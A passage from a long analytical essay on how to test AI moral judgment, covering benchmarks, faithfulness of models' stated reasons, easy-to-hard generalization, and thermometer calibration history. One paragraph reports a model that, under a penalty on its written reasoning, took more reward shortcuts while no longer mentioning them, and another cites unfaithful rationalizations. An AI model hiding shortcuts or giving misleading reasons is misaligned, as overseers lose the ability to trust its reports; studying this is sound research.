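- 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations
- 50% of those about helping someone to act
- 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically

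On the last group, scores ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for the larger of two Qwen3 models. Overall scores barely correlated with the models' results in mathematics and programming.

Even 48% may not be bad. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side, the builders had philosophers write good essays of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the rubrics seem fairly neutral between verdicts. But even these essays left out much of what other philosophers had put in the rubrics.

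Zhu and Lazar blame the lists of criteria. The instructions for *MoReBench* called for criteria that most good answers would meet, but many of the experts' criteria required a particular phrasing or bundled several points together. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check its work. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

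This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, since both models that revised the exam also took it. The revised exam also hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Perhaps small models reason about these dilemmas almost as well as large ones. Or perhaps the new criteria are so general that almost any sensible essay meets them, in which case the exam has the same weakness as a test made of moral fixed points.

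Evaluators still write the standard when they mark a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. More than four fifths of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so a model could score well by predicting what philosophers from those countries like to see mentioned. A board that marks reasoning still relies on its first assumption, that its own answers are mostly right, but the answers are now about which considerations matter.

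The move does let the board mark an answer to a contested question, though, which it can't do with verdicts alone. Its members can't agree on a verdict about the macaques, but they could probably agree that a good answer must discuss the animals' suffering, the lives at stake, the chance that the vaccine will fail and the possibility of testing it another way. However, most of them already accept that all these things matter. They disagree about how much each one matters, and a list of points to mention doesn't settle that.

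### Reasonable judges instead of correct ones

Snoswell and colleagues would go further and largely stop asking whether a model's verdicts are correct. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 68 evaluated verdicts and 52 compared them with some reference standard, such as the majority view of crowdworkers. They think no such standard counts as ground truth except in extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, different ways of combining their opinions give different results, and the combined opinions may be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent.

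Suppose a board of three should approve an experiment only if it is both necessary and humane. Ann thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is necessary but cruel, and Carla thinks it is humane but unnecessary. Two of the three think it is necessary and two think it is humane, but two vote against it. A model trained to match the majority on every question would learn an incoherent position that none of the three holds.

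Snoswell and colleagues propose looking for what we expect of one another in a society where people disagree. A reasonable judge stays within the range of acceptable verdicts, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes mistakes that others can understand. These conditions suit a board that wants a colleague, but they are much less useful to one that wants the answer about the macaques, because two judges could meet all four and still disagree. The evaluators also have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and their settled cases are the obvious place to start.

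Their second condition is that a model's justifications must be the real reasons for its verdicts, not merely persuasive. None of the 69 papers had tested this.

### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

There is good evidence that the reasons a model gives for an answer are sometimes not what led it to that answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option in new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the final answer changed. If it doesn't change, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. They found that more capable models often depended less on their written reasoning.

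Penalising a model's written reasoning can make it a less reliable record of what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that when a training run accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers who trained a model on a board's marks for moral reasoning could similarly teach it to leave out whatever lost marks.

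Moral explanations have the same weakness. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that, regardless of size or prompt, they overwhelmingly appealed to universal principles, as people do at the highest stages of a well-known psychological scale of moral development. Most people don't talk like this. Some models also chose actions that didn't fit the principles they had just given. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training may be responsible, though it notes that its evidence is only correlational.

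One can also check whether a model applies a principle in all the cases it should. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models dilemmas in which someone's demographic group ought to be irrelevant. Sometimes the text named the group, and sometimes the model had to infer it from clues. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the model had to infer the group, even when it inferred correctly. If a commitment to equal treatment had produced all the fair decisions, leaving out the label would have made no difference. The effect is modest, but it clearly shows that right verdicts depended partly on how much the question looked like a test of fairness, which should not have mattered.

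Henselmans and colleagues examined moral reasoning more directly, using 200 dilemmas without a clearly preferable answer. They separated the reasoning nine models produced before a verdict from the justification the models gave afterwards. They used a judge model to identify the main type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and to put that type's critical questions to the model that wrote it. For an argument from consequences, one question could be how likely those consequences were. Two judge models then scored whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient.

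The models defended themselves well, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.89 out of 1. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, failed on at least one measure in about half of their defences, mostly because they qualified their claims under questioning, not because they contradicted themselves. Qualifying a claim may be sensible on a question like the one about the macaques, but the scoring could not distinguish wise concessions from evasive ones.

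Henselmans and colleagues count these results against the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, on which an imitation of moral reasoning should collapse when someone challenges its individual steps. That seems right, but a good barrister can defend a position under questioning without having reached it by the arguments she gives. A model can evidently also defend a verdict well without judging consistently, since the same researchers report that these models fail the tests in a companion paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which looks for coherence across a model's verdicts.

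The study's most relevant finding is that the justification and the earlier reasoning used different main types of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas in every model that could be compared, and on 42% for Llama 3.3. Some of this is probably noise, since a single judge model did the classifying and a text can contain two arguments of similar importance. But noise would not explain the shift toward arguments from consequences, which made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A board that read only the justifications would think the models gave more weight to consequences than their reasoning suggests.

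The earlier reasoning isn't a transparent record either, as the experiments with the first option show, and outsiders often can't read it. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so Henselmans and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison. For Claude and Gemini, they had only the companies' summaries, which can misrepresent the reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to avoid relying on a model's written reasons by studying its internal computation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence of why the model gave its answer than anything it writes, because the researchers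 changed the supposed reason and the answer changed too.

For the macaques, a researcher would look for a representation of the animals' suffering, suppress it, and see whether the model still called the experiment wrong. Henselmans and colleagues judge that current methods can find causal links of this kind in smaller models but can't yet confirm that a moral verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations. Part of the difficulty, as in the table of two rules, is that people who write about suffering usually also condemn it. A representation that becomes active when a model reads about burning cats might therefore stand for the suffering, for people's disapproval, or for a mixture of both. To find out which, researchers first have to think of cases where only one of the two is present.

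### People rationalize too

People don't reliably give faithful explanations of their moral judgments, so if rationalizing disqualifies a judge, it disqualifies human judges too. In a Swedish experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues gave people a questionnaire on moral issues and used a conjuring trick to reverse some of the statements after they had answered. Most people failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

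So the board can't demand that a model's explanations always be faithful. It can still ask how far to rely on them, but it knows less about this for models than for people. Members know from long experience how colleagues deceive themselves, usually in favour of their own interests or their friends. A colleague who gives a bad reason in public also often feels bound by it at the next meeting, while a model that explains itself in one conversation may carry nothing over to the next. Snoswell and colleagues think a justification is valuable only if the judge would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases.

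The board can test this, even on contested cases. Suppose the model gives the macaques' suffering as its main reason for forbidding the experiment. In a fresh conversation, the board describes the same experiment on animals that are unconscious throughout. Nobody has to know the right answer to either question. If suffering was the real ground, the verdict should usually change, though sometimes another reason will be enough to sustain it. Say that taking away a real ground changes the verdict 80% of the time, and taking away a merely decorative one changes it 20% of the time. If the board does this with the main reasons given in ten different disputes, and the verdict changes in eight of them, the likelihood ratio is

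(0.8 ÷ 0.2)⁸ × (0.2 ÷ 0.8)² = 4⁶ ≈ 4,100

in favour of the view that the model's stated reasons are generally its real ones. A judge with sincere but terrible reasons would do just as well, so the members would still have to decide whether the reasons were good. They could also take the test themselves before the model does, to find out what score it is fair to expect.

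## Does success on easy cases carry over to contested ones?

Even if the board finds that the model's stated reasons are its real ones, it still has to assume that a model that is right about burning cats and broken promises will also be right about the macaques. AI researchers have tested a similar assumption in science, mathematics and programming. When a model trained on easy examples performs well on hard ones, they call it easy-to-hard generalization. The board uses easy cases to test its model, not to train it, but it also assumes that one ability produces right answers to both easy and hard questions.

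### College science from third-grade questions

Developers often train models on questions with known answers, but for very hard questions those answers are expensive to get and often wrong. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could be trained on easy questions to answer hard ones. They used four sets of questions: grade-school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, such as school grade, an expert's rating and the number of steps in the solution.

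They gave the hard questions to several models, mainly Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. In the simplest version, the model first saw no solved examples, eight or ten easy ones, or the same number of hard ones. The researchers then compared its accuracy on the hard questions:

supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy after none) ÷ (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy after none)

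If a model gets 50% of test questions right with no examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones, the easy examples produced 80% of the improvement that the hard ones did. In the experiments, this figure was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college-level questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

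Hase and colleagues think the model had already learned college physics in its earlier training, since a few questions for nine-year-olds couldn't have taught it, and that the examples got it to use what it had learned. They suggest that a model may represent true statements in much the same way whatever their subject or difficulty, in which case easy examples would be enough to make it give true answers to hard questions.

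The board's hope would be reasonable if models represented moral rightness like this. But the physics was in the training text because physicists had already worked it out, whereas writers still disagree about animal experiments. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that are nearly impossible for people to label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the test questions.

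### Grading instead of solving

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They gave their models questions and solutions for levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

It is often easier to recognise a good solution than to write one, so the researchers trained a second model, the evaluator, to check solutions to easy problems step by step. They then used its grades on problems of every level. A small model that practised with these grades solved 34.0% of 500 test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model, which had trained on all five levels. A larger model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, and when the evaluator's grades decided among them, it reached 52.5%. (Today's models find such problems easy.)

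The small model's improvement was mostly on the easy problems:

| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice with the evaluator | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After practice | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

These percentages amount to about 23 more easy problems and three more hard ones. The evaluator itself carried over better, since using it to choose among many solutions helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

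This may be because a hard proof consists largely of steps like those in easy proofs. An argument about the macaques also has some steps like those in easy cases, such as inferring from what the protocol allows how much the animals will suffer. But the board disagrees about how to weigh the animals against several thousand people, and a judge gets no practice at such weighing from the case of the burning cat.

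### Weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied the related problem of how people might supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. In place of human supervisors, they used a model about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 system, and trained GPT-4 on its answers. The weaker model answered both easy and hard questions, and was often wrong. GPT-4 was more accurate than the weaker model when trained on correct answers, and the researchers measured how much of that gap it closed when trained on the weaker model's answers.

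On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 did better than its teacher, typically covering about half of that distance. It covered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep its confident answers where the teacher disagreed. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, strong models covered only about 10%. The researchers left the reason for this difference as an open question.

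Four of the 22 tasks came from ETHICS, the benchmark that supplied Delphi with clear-cut cases. So these experiments included moral questions, though they would have been mostly settled ones. Burns and colleagues hid the task names in their detailed results for confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell which results belong to the moral tasks.

A student model can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but this is only partly reassuring because nobody had previously trained these students to imitate small models. Burns and colleagues expect future systems to be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy.

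An appendix to the paper describes an experiment that tests whether training models on easy chess puzzles helps them solve harder ones. The puzzles' difficulty ratings are based on how well people do on them. Models trained on puzzles rated 1,200 or below often improved on puzzles rated up to at least 1,500, but they did not improve on puzzles rated above 2,000 and sometimes got slightly worse.

### Weaker results since

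In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They ranked the questions in six sets by difficulty, using published results from thousands of models, and divided each set into ten equal groups. They then trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, the models sometimes did worse than with no training.

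Kordi and colleagues think that earlier researchers overestimated transfer because they used only two or three levels of difficulty, usually defined by human standards. The method of training may matter too. Hase and colleagues got many of their results by showing a large model a few examples, which doesn't change the model's parameters. Kordi and colleagues retrained every parameter of much smaller models, which may have damaged abilities those models already had.

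They also found that human measures of difficulty hardly correlate with difficulty for models. The board chose its settled cases because people find them easy, but some might be hard for a model, for reasons no member would guess.

To rank the questions, the researchers used a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

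This is close to the board's assumption in mathematical form, because it uses a single number for ability on both easy and hard questions. If it held for moral judgment, a judge who gets 95% of settled cases right would get 49% right on cases three units harder, while a judge who gets 99% of settled cases right would get 83%. The formula suits questions with many possible answers, since anyone can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. So even if competence extends to contested cases, a difference between judges that twenty settled questions could easily miss may become very large. The board also can't work out how many units harder the macaque case is, because estimating difficulty this way requires knowing which answers were right.

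Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets make these methods look better than they are. In those sets, no other feature of an answer stands out to the model more than its truth, the training examples are balanced, and every question has a well-defined answer. The researchers built sets that lacked each of these advantages, and no method they tried worked reliably on any of them. Truth may well not be the most salient feature in contested moral cases, because whether people approve of an act could stand out to a model more than whether the act is right. Some of these cases may also lack a well-defined answer.

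*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme example of an answer that doesn't stand out, a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labelled examples or being told about this preference, a model did no better than chance at picking the better poem. A moral truth that nobody has thought of yet might be just as hard to get out of a model.

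*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak teachers still fall short of models trained on correct answers, and that a teacher's confident errors do far more damage when the new questions differ from the old ones. For teachers with systematic biases, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. In ethics, this could entrench any bias that the student held as confidently as its teacher did.

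Easy examples can therefore bring out an ability that a model already has, most dependably when the test is only somewhat harder than the examples. Nobody has shown that this works reliably when the test is much harder.

### Why people disagree about a case

Researchers could measure all this because they had the answers to the hard questions. A contested moral case has no agreed answer to check against, and whether to expect success on easy cases to carry over to it depends on why people disagree about it.

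Some cases are contested only because they are complicated. Everyone on a transplant committee may agree that kidneys should go to whoever will gain most from them, and still disagree about whether a scoring formula with thirty variables achieves this. Skill on settled cases should help here, much as skill on easy mathematics problems helps with harder ones. But errors accumulate, so a judge who gets each step of an argument right 95% of the time will get ten independent steps all right only about 60% of the time.

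In other cases, values conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses unusually pure examples. A language model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties from four classic books, and a logic program confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Settled cases give little evidence about which duty should win, as the lethal injection example showed. Self-grading doesn't provide that evidence either. The paper reports that models trained to argue about moral dilemmas, with their own assessments as the reward, became decisive but easily swayed.

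People's interests can also distort their judgment. Surgeons and patients might disagree about whether a hospital must publish each surgeon's death rate. If the surgeons object only because they are worried about their careers, the question may be easy for anyone with nothing to lose, and an AI that does well on settled cases should do well on this one. Success on settled cases is perhaps most likely to carry over to disagreements of this kind. But an AI can pick up a bias without having the interest behind it. For example, humans wrote everything it has read about animal experiments, so it may favor human interests over those of the animals.

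Finally, a case may have no determinate answer, perhaps because the considerations on each side are too different to compare. A good judge should then say that there isn't one. A test of only settled cases gives the judge no chance to do this and always rewards it for picking a side. *MET* (2026), a method for training models to reason about moral questions in several languages, allows "ambiguous" as an answer besides yes and no. The board could do the same, if its members could agree on which cases are ambiguous.

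They would probably disagree about the macaques. One member might think her colleagues are protecting their research grants, while they think she undervalues the patients. Another might suspect the question has no answer. The case could easily be contested for several of these reasons at once, and then skill on settled cases would help with only part of it.

### Carl Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog reports it, is to trust whichever AI systems reason best about checkable questions in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. It doesn't use settled moral cases. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or approaches to forming beliefs. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another on general principles. Some would give more weight to simplicity, and others to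 fitting the data. The developers could also combine the views of the best few systems, so the quirks of any one would matter less.

The plan has an advantage over the board's test because its answer key doesn't depend on anyone's moral convictions. A system can't pass by predicting what its evaluators think is right. But two systems could reason in exactly the same way and differ only in how bad they consider an animal's pain to be. They would forecast elections equally well, so the developers couldn't use their forecasting records to decide which one to ask about the macaques.

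Bentham's Bulldog has much the same doubt. Reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with one another, in which case someone who starts with the wrong moral intuitions could reason perfectly and stay wrong. Reasoning well about checkable questions may also mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data. The test would then favour systems with a strong bias towards simple theories, and these might favour a simple moral theory, such as utilitarianism, partly because simple laws describe planetary motion so well.

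The essay's reply is that training a superintelligence might improve its starting intuitions too. Many human intuitions go wrong because of biases, such as failing to grasp how large a problem is, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't have these. That should help with cases that are contested because people are biased or confused, but it is much less clear that it would help where values conflict. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

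Current systems also give some reason to doubt that success on verifiable tasks carries over to other work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Shulman's plan concerns far more capable systems, so this doesn't refute it. But the reviewers shared an idea of what makes a good paper, while the board has no such agreement about verdicts on the macaques and so might not notice a similar drop in quality.

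### Extending concepts to unfamiliar cases

Moral transfer may also differ from mathematical transfer in a more basic way. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes much of philosophy as working out how our concepts apply to cases we don't usually consider. Our existing judgments are like training data, and those cases lie outside it. One of his examples, whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments, is very close to the board's.

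He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing practices to the pigs. Even people with the same values might extend them differently. We might still want an AI system to extend them our way, simply because it is ours, and we might not be able to say what our way is. Teaching a system to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. If he is right, a system could agree with the board on every settled case, reason without error, and still extend the board's values in a way every member would reject.

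Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be capable of the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do that kind of philosophy. Agreement on settled cases is little evidence of this disposition, because two ways of extending a concept may differ only on unfamiliar cases.

Carlsmith also explains why ethics is harder to check than other subjects where the answers come late or not at all. A forecaster who makes predictions about 2050 can practise on questions that will be resolved next month, whereas no event ever shows that a moral verdict was right. We can see where people come to agree, but Carlsmith points out that whether they are right is a different question, and that consensus feels much less like "ground truth".

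### An experiment on moral transfer

*MoralReason* (2025) trained models to apply a moral theory to ambiguous cases, then tested them on new ones. Their scores for following the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. So a model can learn to apply a theory to unfamiliar cases, but someone has to choose which theory it learns.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect moral themes in plain statements, then tested them on stories about dilemmas. Probes for care and fairness still worked well, but those for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. Even these could rank two texts correctly over 90% of the time, but the cut-off between yes and no had shifted. The probes detect what a text is about,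 not whether an act is right, but a moral judge could fail in a similar way. It might learn from settled cases to rank acts sensibly, but draw the line between right and wrong in the wrong place in contested ones.

An experiment closer to the board's question would need hard moral cases with some kind of answer key. Disputes that people eventually resolve could provide one:

1. Write a thousand new moral cases and keep those on which people divide fairly evenly at first.
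2. Give each case to several separate panels, which study the facts and argue about them. Keep the cases on which nearly all the panels reach the same verdict.
3. Test fifty models of varying ability on ordinary settled cases and on these resolved ones, and see whether the models that do better on the first set also do better on the second.
4. Train one copy of a model on settled cases and another on some of the resolved cases, and leave a third copy untrained. Test all three on the remaining resolved cases.

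The third step tests the board's assumption directly. The fourth would let the researchers use the formula from Hase and colleagues. If the untrained copy matched the panels 60% of the time, the copy trained on settled cases 66% and the copy trained on resolved cases 72%, then training on settled cases would have closed half of the gap between the other two copies. The researchers should also record why people disagreed at first, since transfer is likely to be better where the panels had to work out complicated facts than where they had to weigh conflicting values.

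The fifty models should also take a mathematics test. If their mathematics scores predicted success on the resolved cases as well as their scores on the settled moral cases did, general intelligence might explain the whole result, and the board could stop using the settled cases.

Good results would not show that the models were right, since a model that only predicted what people would think after reflection would also do well. The experiment leaves out every case that the panels failed to resolve, and after months of argument the macaque case looks like one of them. Some of the unresolved cases may have no answer, and the rest may be so much harder that transfer from easier cases weakens, as it did in the experiments by Kordi and colleagues.

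A bad result would be easier to interpret. If the models that did best on settled cases did no better than the others on disputes that people later resolved, the board would have little reason to expect success on settled cases to carry over to unresolved disputes.

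## How do scientists trust an instrument beyond the range of known standards?

Before reliable thermometers existed, scientists had much the same problem with heat as the research board has with morality. They could check an instrument only in a range they already knew something about, but they wanted to use it outside that range. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they managed this over more than two centuries, with some errors of thousands of degrees.

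### Building a thermometer without a thermometer

A thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded. To turn that into a temperature, you need a rule connecting the two. To find the rule by experiment, you would have to measure the temperature some other way, and nobody had one. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that depends on a law of nature.

People began by looking for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* list early candidates such as melting butter, deep cellars, the heat of blood and the hottest water a hand could bear. A thermoscope, a thermometer without numbers, could show whether a candidate was fixed. If its liquid rose to the same height every time someone put it in boiling water, boiling was probably a fixed point. People trusted the thermoscope because it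 usually agreed with their sense of hot and cold.

The boiling point of water turned out to be less fixed than it looked. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, describes how the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boils. Air pressure explained part of this, but the vessel mattered too. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and 100.0°C in metal. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, wanted to see how water boiled without dissolved air, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively.

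Scientists made the boiling point a reliable fixed point by specifying how to produce it. They corrected for pressure, put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, and left ordinary impurities alone. The steam temperature later turned out to depend on dust in the air, which nobody had thought to remove. The board's anchors also need their conditions specified. Breaking the promise to the neighbour is clearly wrong only if nobody else can drive her, so the board has to include that in the question.

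### Regnault's test

Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one marked at the same two points reads 44°C and a water one 26°C. De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperatures, but the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and the chemist John Dalton pointed out that nobody had shown this.

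In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test that avoided such assumptions. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He built mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass, and at about 350°C two of them differed by 6.5°C. His air thermometers, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3°C of each other. He concluded that scientists should use only air thermometers above 100°C.

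Regnault's test assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time. It can rule out an instrument, but passing it doesn't prove an instrument right. According to NYU's notes, several types of thermometer might each agree perfectly with themselves and disagree with the other types. The same could easily happen with moral judges. The board uses the same kind of test when it rewords a case and checks that the model's verdict stays the same, and a strict utilitarian and a strict Kantian could both pass. If some contested cases have no single right answer, the test's assumption is false for those cases.

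### Rough standards that improve on themselves

If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. But a thermoscope shows that the water is the same temperature throughout. People first trusted the thermoscope because its readings matched what they felt, but they then used it to correct their sense of touch.

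Chang calls this epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. He compares it to looking at his scratched glasses while wearing them and still seeing the scratches. The new standard has to agree with the old one reasonably well, but not everywhere.

One of his examples shows how an error can shrink. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. The vessel ought to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find out. The solution is to guess, measure, reset the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose that the liquids alone would settle at 40°C and that the vessel contributes a tenth of the result:

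reading = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × starting temperature of the vessel

If the vessel starts at 50°C, the first reading is 41°C. Starting the vessel at 41°C gives 40.1°C, and the next round gives 40.01°C. The first guess was ten degrees too high, but the error shrinks with each round because the liquids determine nine tenths of every reading. If the vessel determined the whole reading, it would stay at 50°C in every round.

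### Mercury in the cold

In the 1730s the naturalist Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F in Siberia. He reported that birds fell from the air as if dead, and that his thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". In St Petersburg in 1759, Joseph Adam Braun put a mercury thermometer into a mixture of acid and snow and watched the reading fall to −100°F, then in later trials to −244°F and −352°F.

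The mercury in their thermometers had frozen, and both men mistook its sharp contraction as it solidified for a drop in temperature. Cavendish's *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783) gives the most extreme case, a thermometer that sank to −450°F in a mixture that was never colder than −46°F. The same kind of thermometer had worked properly at temperatures above mercury's freezing point.

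Cavendish had designed an apparatus to find that freezing point, and Thomas Hutchins used it at Hudson's Bay. Hutchins put a small mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled both in a freezing mixture. Scientists had recently learned that a freezing liquid gives off heat, which keeps it at one temperature until it is all solid. The inner thermometer should therefore stop falling when the mercury around it began to freeze. It stayed at −40°F for about half an hour, while a second mercury thermometer, placed directly in the freezing mixture, kept falling.

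Hutchins also had two alcohol thermometers, which showed how cold the mixture really was. Blagden notes in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783) that Braun had used alcohol thermometers too, and claimed that they fell to at least 100 degrees below zero. Braun was evidently puzzled that they fell less than the mercury ones. Blagden trusted Braun's readings less than those from Hudson's Bay because Braun was convinced that freezing mercury took enormous cold. A second instrument is a poor check when the person reading it expects a particular result.

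Cavendish still had to assume that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point. In 1837 Claude Pouillet tested the result with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current from a junction of two metals. He had first checked it against an air thermometer. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. (The modern figure is about −39°C.) These instruments relied on air, alcohol and an electric current, and there is no obvious reason why all three would be off by the same amount at the same point.

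### Wedgwood's clay

At the other end of the scale, the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of his kilns, where mercury would have boiled. He knew that clay shrinks more in a hotter fire, so in 1782 he proposed measuring heat by how much a small piece of clay had shrunk. To convert his degrees into Fahrenheit, he compared the expansion of a piece of silver with a mercury thermometer at low temperatures and with the clay at higher ones. He calculated that his scale started at about 1,077°F and that each degree on it equaled 130 degrees Fahrenheit.

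| Melting point | Clay degrees | Wedgwood's conversion | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 | 4,587°F | 1,984°F |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717°F | 1,763°F |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237°F | 1,948°F |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977°F | 2,100–2,190°F |

Wedgwood had set the starting point of his scale too high and made each degree too large, and he had no reason to think that clay shrinks evenly. His readings also had the melting points of copper and silver in the wrong order, which no conversion rule could have corrected.

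His critics estimated furnace temperatures by other means, including the amount of ice a hot object melted, the time it took to cool, the expansion of platinum, and air thermometers made of platinum or gold. For the melting point of cast iron, these methods agreed only roughly, giving figures from about 1,600°F to 3,500°F, but all were far below Wedgwood's 17,977°F. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks each method was as badly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

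Scientists eventually found a better reason in theory to prefer gas thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. His work with James Joule then helped scientists connect that definition to real gas thermometers and correct for their departures from it.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that evidence alone can settle whether a new instrument works. Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but they need a good instrument to find out which results are correct. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress, and thinks scientists get out of it by negotiation, in which careers and interests play a part. The regress resembles the fuel gauge problem, except that scientists have competing instruments and no independent way to check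 them.

His main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves, ripples in space. Six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber or the others had built bad detectors, but nobody could tell which without knowing whether the waves were there.

Allan Franklin replies that physicists could test the detectors on a known signal (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Experiment in Physics*, 1998). Weber's critics sent sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up. Weber couldn't detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Weber had also reported matching signals from two detectors when the recordings were four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result, even though they followed no formal rule.

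Collins denies that calibrating an instrument with a substitute signal gives an independent reason to trust it. He has a point, since a detector might respond to a pulse of sound and still miss a gravitational wave. How much this matters depends on how similar the two signals are. A physicist who checks a new spectrometer on the known light of hydrogen and then uses it on an unknown gas is measuring light both times. Franklin says that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of physics.

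The burning cat case gives the board a test with a known answer, as the pulse of sound did for physicists. If the model fails it, the board should reject the model, much as physicists rejected Weber's result. If the model passes, Collins's doubt remains, because the macaque case requires weighing serious considerations against each other and the burning cat case doesn't.

### Which conditions do moral judges meet?

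The history of the thermometer suggests three conditions for trusting an instrument where nobody has checked it directly:

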